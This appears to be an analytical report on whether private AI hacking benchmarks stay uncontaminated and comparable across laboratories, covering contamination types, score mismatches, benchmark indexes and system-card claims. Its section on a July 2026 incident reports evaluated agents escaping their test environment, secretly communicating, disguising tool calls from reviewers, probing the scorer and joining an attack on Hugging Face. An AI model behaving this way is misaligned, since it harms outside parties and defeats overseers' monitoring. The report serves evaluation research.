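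| Distributional | It trained on many tasks with the same pattern | A new cipher task built on a standard contest template | Alter the tasks without changing the skill, and compare scores |
| Acquired | It gets the answer during the test | A flag left in a configuration file | Isolate and clean the environment, and read transcripts |

Privacy prevents only direct contamination, and only while nobody leaks the tasks. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity among the fields where derivative contamination is endemic, because experts in these fields document the facts publicly before anyone turns them into a test. Their claim fits scenarios like Irregular's, which start from real incidents, but it is too strong for tasks that an expert invents from scratch.

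Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by a route other than the skill the evaluator claims to measure. Human attackers read incident reports too, so a model that has read one is still fairly tested on whether it can repeat known attacks on a new network. The same report would contaminate a test of whether the model can plan an attack of its own. An evaluator therefore has to state which skill the tasks are meant to measure before anyone can judge whether they are contaminated.

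Few evaluators report what they did about any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports, 38 of which counted towards the results. None of the 38 addressed all five types. Only two, both benchmark papers, fully reported a safeguard against direct contamination, and none of the 12 system cards mentioned one. The audit has two weaknesses. The coders' agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because almost every answer was "absent". They also looked only at the first capability score in each document, so safeguards described in a later chapter on hacking would not have counted.

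### Prompts on the developer's servers

When an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the harness sends those servers the opening prompt and the output of every command. By the end of a successful attempt, they have received the task's files, a working exploit and the flag. Irregular says its private scenario suite is already in use with frontier models.

There is little evidence on how often tasks escape this way. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balloccu and colleagues, who estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. The estimate was not specific to hacking, and exposed samples don't necessarily become training data. A developer may delete the prompts, and an access agreement can forbid it to train on them. But outsiders cannot confirm that it complied, and a transcript of a successful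 attack would be useful training material. If the developer wrote the private tasks itself, there is no contract, only a rule that one team must keep its transcripts from another.

A leak could also make progress between models look faster than it was. Angulo and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. If the same is true of hacking tests, a leak would raise a larger successor's score more than its predecessor's.

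### Reusing the same tasks

A developer can make a private task set less reliable without training on it, by using the scores to make decisions. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve half of all tasks of a certain kind. It tests them all on the same 50 private tasks and releases the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the released version would score about 63% on average, although its true rate is 50%. Versions of the same model tend to solve the same tasks, so the real inflation would be smaller.

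In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) worked out how large a hidden test must be to stay reliable through k rounds of such use. If developers learn only when a model clearly beats the previous best on a single score, the required size grows with log k. If the test has many criteria that users can weight as they like, the required size can grow with √k in the worst case. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

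They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final one. When the leaderboard showed results for separate tasks, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. That fell to 49% when the leaderboard showed only overall scores that set a new record. The attack took at least 2,048 submissions per benchmark. No one would do this by accident with a hacking test, because at *ExploitBench* prices, one pass through the 41 bugs with GPT-5.5 costs about $2,100, and 2,048 passes would cost more than $4 million.

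Ordinary reuse seems to do much less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle machine-learning contests that found little sign of severe overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews a study in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because developers had overfitted.

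This is only partly reassuring for hacking tests, which are far smaller. One of those image benchmarks, CIFAR-10, has 10,000 test images, so chance moves a score by half a point at most. On AISI's 71 CTF tasks, chance moves a score by about six points, so a developer who chooses models by their scores selects much more for luck. Developers who run the tests themselves can also read the transcripts, find out why their model failed a private task, and train it on the missing skill. A higher score on the same tasks would not show whether the model had become better at hacking in general or only at this evaluator's tasks.

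### New tasks built from familiar ideas

People who write private tasks draw on the same ciphers, web flaws and contest traditions as everyone else. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested how far models depend on a task's familiar appearance. They rewrote the code of 16 public Python CTF tasks without changing the weakness, producing 24 versions of each task, including the original. They then ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

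Renaming the variables, or adding one sort of useless code, had little effect, and average success stayed above 80%. Renaming everything and adding four sorts of useless code at once lowered it to 56%, and heavy obfuscation lowered it to below 30%. The models evidently did not need the original names to recognise a task. But renaming leaves the weakness unchanged, so a remembered method would still work, and the result doesn't rule out memory. Most of the tasks were also easy enough that models would not have needed to remember a method. The drop under obfuscation is also hard to interpret, because the models had more work to do before they could read the code.

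The method would still be useful for private sets, because an evaluator could rewrite its tasks this way and publish the difference in scores without revealing the tasks. A large drop after a trivial change would suggest that models were relying on a familiar template.

Training material that resembles a test can raise scores even on tasks that are new to the model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that require the same solution as a test question but use different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

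They then trained models on near-equivalents of half of a test's questions. On MuSR, a reasoning test, scores rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out. Even when near-equivalents made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data, scores on the left-out half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test stayed flat, which suggests that the models learned the style of the test more than general reasoning.

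The result is less certain for hacking. The main experiments used a small model and no security tasks. The data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched contained no near-equivalents of MuSR questions, so the "realistic" rate comes from other tests. The related test was also hard enough that the model scored close to chance, so a modest real gain in reasoning might not have shown up.

If the effect carries over, publishing a sample of tasks could inflate scores on the tasks that stay private, which would make the gap between published and private scores a weaker test for leaks. On MuSR, scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half, so there would have been no gap. On a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the questions added 11.5 points to that half and 6.5 to the other, so the 5-point gap would have shown less than half of the inflation on the seen questions.

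Companies already sell training material of this kind. Turing's *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need* advertises one set of security tasks for both training and evaluating frontier models, with 50 available and 30 added each week. A developer that buys such tasks could not check whether they resemble another evaluator's private test, because it cannot see that test. The advertisement is not evidence that any developer has trained on tasks close to a private test.

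### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on a hacking benchmark with their safety classifiers switched off. According to Angulo and colleagues, who compare the published accounts, agents meant to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages through shared infrastructure. They also escaped the test environment, and about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 10 to 13 July.

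OpenAI at first said that the agents had been after the benchmark's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was carried out by two METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor, who spent six days at OpenAI. They judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Most of the agents already had correct flags by then, having worked out how the benchmark generated them, which was possible from its published code. They carried on because they wrongly assumed that the scorer also checked how they had found the flag.

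The agents got their answers from public code, so the incident does not prove that test answers cannot be kept secret. Keeping that code private or using a new long, random flag for each run would probably have made this harder. The random flag would also have let the evaluator publish everything else. The investigators did not examine the agents' final submissions, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any reported score was affected.

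The incident does show that private material is only as safe as the place where it is stored. The agents downloaded private datasets from Hugging Face, and an evaluator's hidden tasks could have been among such files whether or not the agents were looking for them. An evaluator that stores tasks on another company's servers relies on that company to protect them from the models being tested. This was one event, with safeguards deliberately relaxed, so it can't show how often this might happen.

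It also weakens the evidence that evaluators usually give for a clean run. The investigators estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained tool calls the agents had deliberately disguised. The cases they found were conspicuous, and a search for subtler ones found none, but tampering that worked perfectly would leave no trace. OpenAI says it first saw unauthorised internet access in late May, weeks before the attack. An evaluator that claims its test was sealed therefore needs records from outside the test environment, such as logs of network traffic. Angulo and colleagues suggest planting distinctive strings in the answer key so that the evaluator can notice if a model has retrieved it.

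### Tasks with no known solution

Evaluators can avoid leaked solutions by setting tasks that nobody has solved. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark, released in June 2026, that uses real phones, databases, networks and web services with no planted weaknesses. Each task specifies the system, the goal and the starting position. In one, the model starts from a phone app with no special permissions and must extract a file from the Downloads folder. The system reveals a hidden flag only if the model reaches the goal. Irregular reports that models have found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that one model combined several of them to reach private information on a phone.

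A model cannot have memorised an exploit that nobody has written, but some of the tasks use old software with known bugs. Irregular labels these separately because they test a different skill. Without an existing exploit, nobody knows in advance how hard a task is or whether it can be solved. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system and how closely security researchers have already examined it, then revises its estimate after seeing what models do. This is somewhat circular, because if a model solves a task rated very hard, either the model is very good or the rating was wrong. Irregular therefore judges models on the whole suite instead of on single tasks, and records partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone. If a model that should be confined to the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past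 a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal.

Successes are more convincing than failures here, since a working exploit can be verified without an answer key. But outsiders have to wait to see one, because Irregular first reports each vulnerability to the company responsible, and publishing the transcript before there is a fix would give attackers a working method. Once the company confirms and fixes the bug, outsiders have independent evidence that it was real, which is more than they get from most private tests. But by then the updated system no longer has the bug, and later models can train on the disclosure. Outsiders could restore the old version and repeat the test, but with a newer model they would be testing its ability to exploit a known bug.

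Irregular accepts that a June run of one model and a September run of another are not comparable, even on the same version of the benchmark, because tasks may have become easier in between. To measure progress, it would have to retest the old model alongside the new one, which is possible only until the developer retires the old model. FrontierCyber also exposes its tasks to the developer's servers. When a hosted model succeeds, its developer receives a transcript containing an exploit for a bug that nobody has fixed.

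### How to check whether a private set is still clean

The most direct check is to write fresh tasks of the same difficulty and run the same model on both sets. An older model can serve as the control if its training ended before the evaluator first used the old set. Suppose the older model solves 40% of each set, and a new model solves 70% of the old tasks but 60% of the fresh ones. The new model has improved by 20 points on tasks it cannot have been trained on, and the other 10 points on the old set may come from exposure. In small sets, a 10-point gap could be due to chance, unless several models show the same pattern.

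An evaluator can check for contamination by withholding a random part of its task set from all developers. It then runs each new model on the used tasks and on a slice of the reserve. Because the split was random, any difference between the scores should come from chance or exposure. Each slice is exposed once the evaluator has used it, so the reserve eventually runs out. The comparison also misses anything that raises both scores, such as training on tasks in the same style. Tasks from different authors would help detect this, but their difficulty would be harder to match.

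No evaluator seems to have published such a comparison for a private set of hacking tasks, though one could easily go unnoticed in a long system card or government report. The closest is Lee and colleagues' comparison of old and live contest tasks, but their old tasks were public, and they had no model from before the old contests to use as a control. AISI's 2024 comparison of private and public tasks concerned leaks from the public ones, and it cannot show whether the private ones have stayed uncontaminated through two more years of testing.

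Such a comparison would also help explain the steep rise in scores on Irregular's hardest private tasks in 2025. Irregular could run the same models on newly written tasks to estimate how much of the rise was real improvement.

Evaluators can also disclose what they don't know about contamination. Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with each score, on which the evaluator marks every type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable, and explains each unknown. Evaluators can resolve two types themselves, by altering their tasks and by checking their own runs. For the other three, they often need the developer to state what it trained on and when. Outsiders can't verify those statements, but a developer that has promised not to train on a private set should at least be willing to put that promise in writing next to the score.

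## Can private results from different laboratories be compared?

Even when no solutions have leaked, two private scores may not show which model is better. To compare them, readers need to know that both laboratories used the same tasks, harness, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule, and that safeguards were on for both models or off for both. They also need to know which version of each model was tested. Changing any one of these can reverse the ranking.

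### How large a mismatch can be

Suppose one laboratory reports pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and another reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt scores 10% at pass@1 and about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²) at pass@12.

Readers cannot reliably convert one figure into the other without the success rate on each task, because the result depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest also scores 10% at pass@1, but its pass@12 is still 10%.

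Safeguards can affect scores even more. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran a range of models on a 39-task version of Cybench, using one harness and the versions of the models available to ordinary customers. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol only 9.4%. Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and solved the other 11. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused every attempt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests without the deployment safeguards, in which Sol performed slightly better than GPT-5.5.

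Kassianik and colleagues also varied the budget, which they set in dollars per attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the tasks with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% with the higher cap, about ten points below DeepSeek at the same cap and almost equal to DeepSeek at the lower one. The same dollar budget buys more tokens from DeepSeek's cheaper model, which averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8. A dollar cap is therefore useful for estimating what an attacker could afford, while a token cap is closer to a comparison of the models themselves.

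Two laboratories could get quite different scores even if both call their computing budgets ample. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two cyber ranges rose with the logarithm of the computation used, with no sign of a plateau, so each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same amount.

Scores on the same public test can measure different things. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports three figures for Mythos 5 on *ExploitBench*. With prompts to keep trying, the model captured an average of 10.80 of the 16 flags per attempt (68%). It captured 78% of the flags at least once over three attempts at each bug. It achieved full code execution in 132 of all 410 attempts, with and without the prompts (32%). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on the same test. Full code execution on every attempt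 would be a much stronger result than capturing every flag at least once, so readers need to know which measure the 100% refers to.

Anthropic also raised the time limit for each attempt from 5 hours to 12. In its later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that its results, obtained with safeguards off, may not be directly comparable to leaderboard entries that reflect the models as deployed.

### How Epoch merged about fifteen tests

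Epoch AI had to deal with many of these mismatches in June 2026, when it combined about fifteen cyber tests into the index that put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend. The appendix explains how Epoch interpreted each score, and the table shows some of the harder cases.

| Test | Score | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CTF set | Pass@12 | OpenAI ran older models in an "original" setup and newer ones in a "refactored" setup |
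| OpenAI's 15 cyber ranges | Pass@16 | OpenAI reports combined pass rates |
| CVE-Bench | Pass@1 | OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments |
| Anthropic's smart-contract test | Pass@8 | Anthropic's main measure is the simulated money stolen |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Average share of steps completed | GPT-4o had a tenth of the other models' token budget |
| ExploitGym | Pass@1 | Perhaps only 65% of the bugs allow the required exploit |
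| XBOW's web test | Success rate | XBOW published odds, and Epoch could not confirm further details |

OpenAI's description of its CTF score is ambiguous. OpenAI runs 16 attempts at each task and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16, a single success among the 16 counts as solving the task, and a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 81% instead of the 72% expected from 12 attempts.

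OpenAI's use of only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 environments also makes its results harder to compare. A model that solves 80% of those 34 might solve anywhere from 68% to 83% of the full 40, depending on how it does on the other six. XBOW reports odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate, which make gaps look larger than success rates do. For example, success rates of 50% and 80% correspond to odds of 1 and 4.

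ExploitGym's creators estimated in private correspondence with Epoch that 60–70% of the test's 898 bugs could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch treated about 584 successes as a perfect score. The test's size depends on the version, as Anthropic describes it as having 869 bugs. Anthropic also has each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended bug, so the judge differs from model to model.

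### How an index links different tests

An index does not have to convert every score to the same measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's general index, places models and tests on a single numerical scale, using a method similar to one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives the formula as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

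where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the published scores. The cyber index uses a modified version of this method.

Models that took several tests link those tests to one another. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and we set the difficulty of test 1 at 100. Model X scores 50% on test 1, so its capability is also 100. It scores 27% on test 2, which puts that test's difficulty at 110. Model Y took only test 2 and scored 50%, so its capability is 110. The formula then predicts that Y would score 73% on test 1.

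This method can handle some mismatches between tests, provided that all the models that took the same test were treated the same way. If a laboratory reports pass@12 for every model on test 2, the test looks easier and the index gives it a lower difficulty. This correction is approximate, because pass@12 follows a slightly different curve. Likewise, Epoch took its CVE-Bench results only from OpenAI's system cards, so the missing six environments do not favour one of those models over another.

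The index is much more vulnerable to an error in a score that links two tests. If a poor harness had limited X to 12% on test 2, the test's estimated difficulty would be 120, and Y's estimated capability would rise by 10 points even though Y had not changed. One bad score has little effect when many models take both tests, but private tests often have only a few models in common, and sometimes none.

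Even OpenAI's own CTF results are not all comparable with one another. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and earlier models in the original setup, and GPT-5 and later models in the refactored one. Because no model was run in both, the CTF results alone cannot be used to measure how much GPT-5 improved on o3. Running o3 again in the new setup would have allowed a direct comparison.

The same gap can exist between companies. A private test that only OpenAI's models have taken helps to rank those models against each other, but not against Anthropic's. To compare the two companies' models, the index needs tests that both have taken, and many of these are public tests on which strong models now score close to the maximum. On test 1, models with capabilities of 140 and 160 would score 98.2% and 99.8%, and a single broken task could hide the difference. Epoch's general index therefore includes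 a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Ranking models on a single scale also assumes that those better at one kind of task tend to be better at the others. Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 18 points on Cybench but lost by 13 on a set of defensive investigations, in which the model searches a company's logs for signs of an attack. The defensive questions are public and old, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the logs, so memory may explain part of the reversal. Epoch's cyber index mostly covers writing exploits but includes one defensive test from Microsoft. Two laboratories' models could swap places in the ranking if an index gave more weight to defence.

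### One private test for several laboratories

A shared test avoids the need for links. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private suite of multi-stage attacks, is the best example in Epoch's index, which takes scores on it from reports by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The scores from Anthropic, Meta and Google are:

- Mythos 5 (Anthropic): 36.7%
- Mythos Preview (Anthropic): 29.2%
- Opus 4.8 (Anthropic): 16.6%
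- Muse Spark (Meta): 0%
- Gemini 3 Pro (Google): 0%

Each figure is the share of attempts in which the model completed the whole scenario. Epoch AI asked Irregular whether the figures from different laboratories were comparable, and Irregular confirmed that they were. This did not require anyone to publish a scenario. Judging comparability requires knowing the conditions behind both scores, and a contractor that supplies the test to several developers is well placed to know them.

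Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro may differ in skill even though both scored zero, because a zero does not show how close a model came to a full solution. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes another model that solved none of the scenarios but often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack.

Scores on a shared test are also comparable only if the test stays the same, and CyScenarioBench has changed. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on nine scenarios, with 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus 5's new score with Mythos 5's score from June gives a gap of 3 points, but the gap is 13 points when both models are scored on the same nine scenarios.

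Anthropic may have left out scenarios that its models could not solve. If the June set had 12 scenarios and neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 4.8 could solve the three that were left out, the newer results would correspond to June scores of about 35% and 18%, close to the published 36.7% and 16.6%. This is only a guess, and a different harness or budget could also have raised both scores.

Irregular's posts on OpenAI's newer models report results on other versions of the suite. Irregular first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28% on 11 scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then gave Sol 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, and referred to 10 scenarios. Astra's 59% and Mythos 5's 47% don't establish which model is better, because neither account gives a token budget for the test, and a large enough difference in budgets could reverse the order. The difference in scenarios could not reverse it alone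 if Anthropic's nine scenarios are all among these ten, since Astra must then have averaged at least 54% on those nine, even if it solved the remaining one every time.

Results from Irregular's newer benchmark, FrontierCyber, show that comparing a new score with an old baseline can be misleading. Sol originally solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), and Astra later solved 86 of 226 (38%), almost four times the rate. But Irregular reports that Sol solved 34 of the same 226 challenges (15%), so Astra's rate on that version was about two and a half times Sol's. Sol's higher score on the later version could reflect easier challenges, a better harness, or vulnerabilities that had become public in the meantime.

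### What rests on the contractor's word

Outsiders cannot check much of what Irregular assured Epoch. They have to trust that the laboratories used the same scenarios, gave the models similar tools and budgets, and counted successes in the same way. Irregular had good reason to know whether the scenarios matched, but it may have known less about how they were run. Anthropic writes that it ran the nine scenarios itself, whereas Irregular evaluated OpenAI's models.

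Some of Irregular's own comparisons give readers even less to check. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more CyScenarioBench challenges than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success, but gives neither model's score. Irregular also ranks GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro above GLM-5.2 on the suite without saying by how much, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the three solved one scenario or five.

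Even an honest assurance can be wrong. Irregular acknowledged in its original description of the suite that it had not fully explored how the settings used to run a model affect the results. A developer that chose different settings could gain an advantage that neither it nor Irregular had measured. Irregular also may not know the real conditions of its own tests, as when it accidentally left an internet connection open in one of its test environments.

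Irregular could remove much of this doubt without revealing the scenarios. Anthropic has already published the code names of its nine scenarios, such as "catfish" and "mutiny". If every report gave the success rate for each named scenario, along with the number of attempts, the harness and the budget, readers could compare two laboratories' models on only the scenarios they shared. Readers would still have to trust that "catfish" was the same scenario each time, unless the reports also gave a version number or a hash.

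Developers can also stop reporting a test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 has no CyScenarioBench result, so readers cannot use that card to compare the model with Astra on that test.

### Government tests and common standards

A government institute can provide the same kind of comparison without relying on developers to run the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. AISI obtained all four scores on one private suite, which makes them easier to compare than figures from four system cards. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is more likely to be real than the 3-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

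AISI's cyber ranges allow a similar comparison, although ten attempts per model can show only large differences. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 in AISI's earlier evaluation. This difference is no evidence that either model is better. AISI later reported 8 of 10 for an early version of Opus 5, in findings that Anthropic reproduces in its system card. If AISI ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 under the same conditions, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in forty.

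Readers still have to check which version of a model the evaluator tested. According to Epoch AI, people disagreed over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 partly because some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the April version was much stronger.

Wider standards were under development in the summer of 2026. According to Axios, US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. This could give officials scores from several laboratories under matched conditions, but the public could use the scores only if the government released them. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners on a common benchmark for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It would measure what an attacker can achieve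 after a jailbreak, not just whether a jailbreak is possible. That could help readers compare the protection that different developers' safeguards provide, which hacking tests run with the safeguards switched off don't measure.

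## Have developers' claims held up? System cards and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers report most of their hacking tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. For most readers, a card is the only account of the private tests behind a safety decision. Readers can check some tests much more thoroughly than others, even within the same card.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

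OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

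OpenAI's evidence consists of six automated tests, tests by Irregular, and attacks on real software under the supervision of OpenAI's own experts. The table lists what a reader needs to judge the scores and how much of it OpenAI gives in the text of the cyber section.

| Item | Given | Missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 41, 183, 869, 262 and 22 for five automated tests | The size of the sixth, a private update of *ExploitBench* |
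| Attempts | Five per bug on *ExploitBench*; one and four on SRE-Bench | The number for the other automated tests |
| Budget | Hours taken by the supervised attacks; a token cap on ExploitGym | The size of that cap |
| Harness | Codex with web access and up to 64 subagents for the supervised attacks | The harness for the automated tests |
| Example task | One *ExploitBench* attempt, in outline | Any of the 22 challenges in the private Sandbox Bench |
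| Uncertainty | A warning about contamination | Margins of error for the cyber scores |
| Outside check | Irregular's results on three private suites | An outside check of the supervised attacks |

Some of these details affect what a score means. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. According to the system card, OpenAI pooled the capabilities Astra demonstrated over five attempts at each bug and gave full marks if any attempt achieved full code execution. The score therefore means that Astra fully exploited every bug at least once in five attempts. A model with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%.

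OpenAI also warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned bug, a flaw from 2023, but then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to achieve code execution. Without this example, readers could not have known that a success on one bug could come from remembering another.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built the private update from bugs disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. The 39% figure and the earlier 100% probably use different measures, so the drop can't all be attributed to contamination. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution. If 39% is the average for single attempts and all the bugs are equally hard, Astra would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts.

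The public tests in the card are easier to check, though not always easy to repeat. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 88.0% on the first attempt on SRE-Bench. SRE-Bench appears to be the test of compiled programs in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, where the public version refused so often that it could have scored at most 69% on the full set, even with a perfect result on the gradable instances. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably tell whether a model had triggered the intended bug, so it added an AI agent to do this and reported the improvement to the maintainer. Until other evaluators adopt the new grader, their scores will not be strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

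On the private Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so Astra is very probably better at these tasks. Its success rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 65% if the targets are treated as a random sample. OpenAI withholds the names of the affected software because all but one of the flaws are zero-days that the software's makers may not have fixed yet.

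### The evidence for the Critical level

None of the public tests directly shows that Astra meets the Critical threshold, since they use known bugs or specially written programs. The most direct evidence comes from the attacks that OpenAI's experts supervised. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating-system kernel from an ordinary local account within 12 hours.

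Irregular's outside tests do not confirm this. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest tier. The two results may not conflict. OpenAI's experts let Astra run for many hours with dozens of subagents, while Irregular may have used smaller budgets, and the two may define "hardened" differently. Still, Irregular did not reproduce the ability that defines the threshold, so OpenAI's decision depends mainly on its own experts' tests, which outsiders can check less than any other part of the card.

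These claims should become easier to check with time. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who can say whether the flaws were real once they have fixed them. A government institute could also repeat the supervised attacks under an access agreement. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists outside cyber tests by CAISI, AISI and Irregular, whereas the section on Astra's cyber capabilities covers only Irregular's.

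OpenAI does keep a dated log of changes to the Astra card. On 22 September, for example, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test. Anyone who had quoted the old figures could see that they were wrong and when OpenAI replaced them.

### Claims about Claude Opus 5.5

The first of two broad claims about hacking in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is that the model equals or beats both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. This depends on which evaluations Anthropic chose to report. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic named five: *ExploitBench*, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, a test on Firefox 147, and one based on OSS-Fuzz, a public programme for finding bugs in open-source software. It also included cyber-range tests by AISI. To judge whether a later model has improved across the board, a reader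 can start by checking which of those tests appear again.

The second claim is that Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. This is harder to check because it depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked. Readers would need to know the budgets and the number of attempts, and ideally an outsider would test the model too.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators who tested the model before release. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, so its work is not a check on the hacking claims. METR also did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

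### The April claim about Mythos Preview

There has been more time to test a claim from an earlier system card. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in critical software. Section 1 of a third-party summary of the system card lists this decision alongside Anthropic's description of a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on its evaluations.

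The claim covers two skills that Epoch AI advises readers to distinguish between. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. An attacker needs both, but a model can be much better at one than the other.

The scores in the card did not settle whether Mythos Preview was a leap in capability. According to *Section 3* of the same summary, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both achieved perfect scores on Cybench, so that test could not show any improvement between them. On CyberGym's known flaws, Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%, so each model improved on the one before it by 16 points.

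Equal gains become harder to make as scores approach the maximum. Opus 4.5 fell 44 points short of Epoch AI's 95% ceiling, Opus 4.6 fell 28 points short and Mythos Preview fell 12 points short. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview removed more than half of the remaining failures, while the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 removed about a third. But Anthropic revised Opus 4.6's score upwards in a later system card, to the 74% that Epoch AI now uses. If Mythos Preview's score would have stayed the same under the revised conditions, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 16 points to 9.

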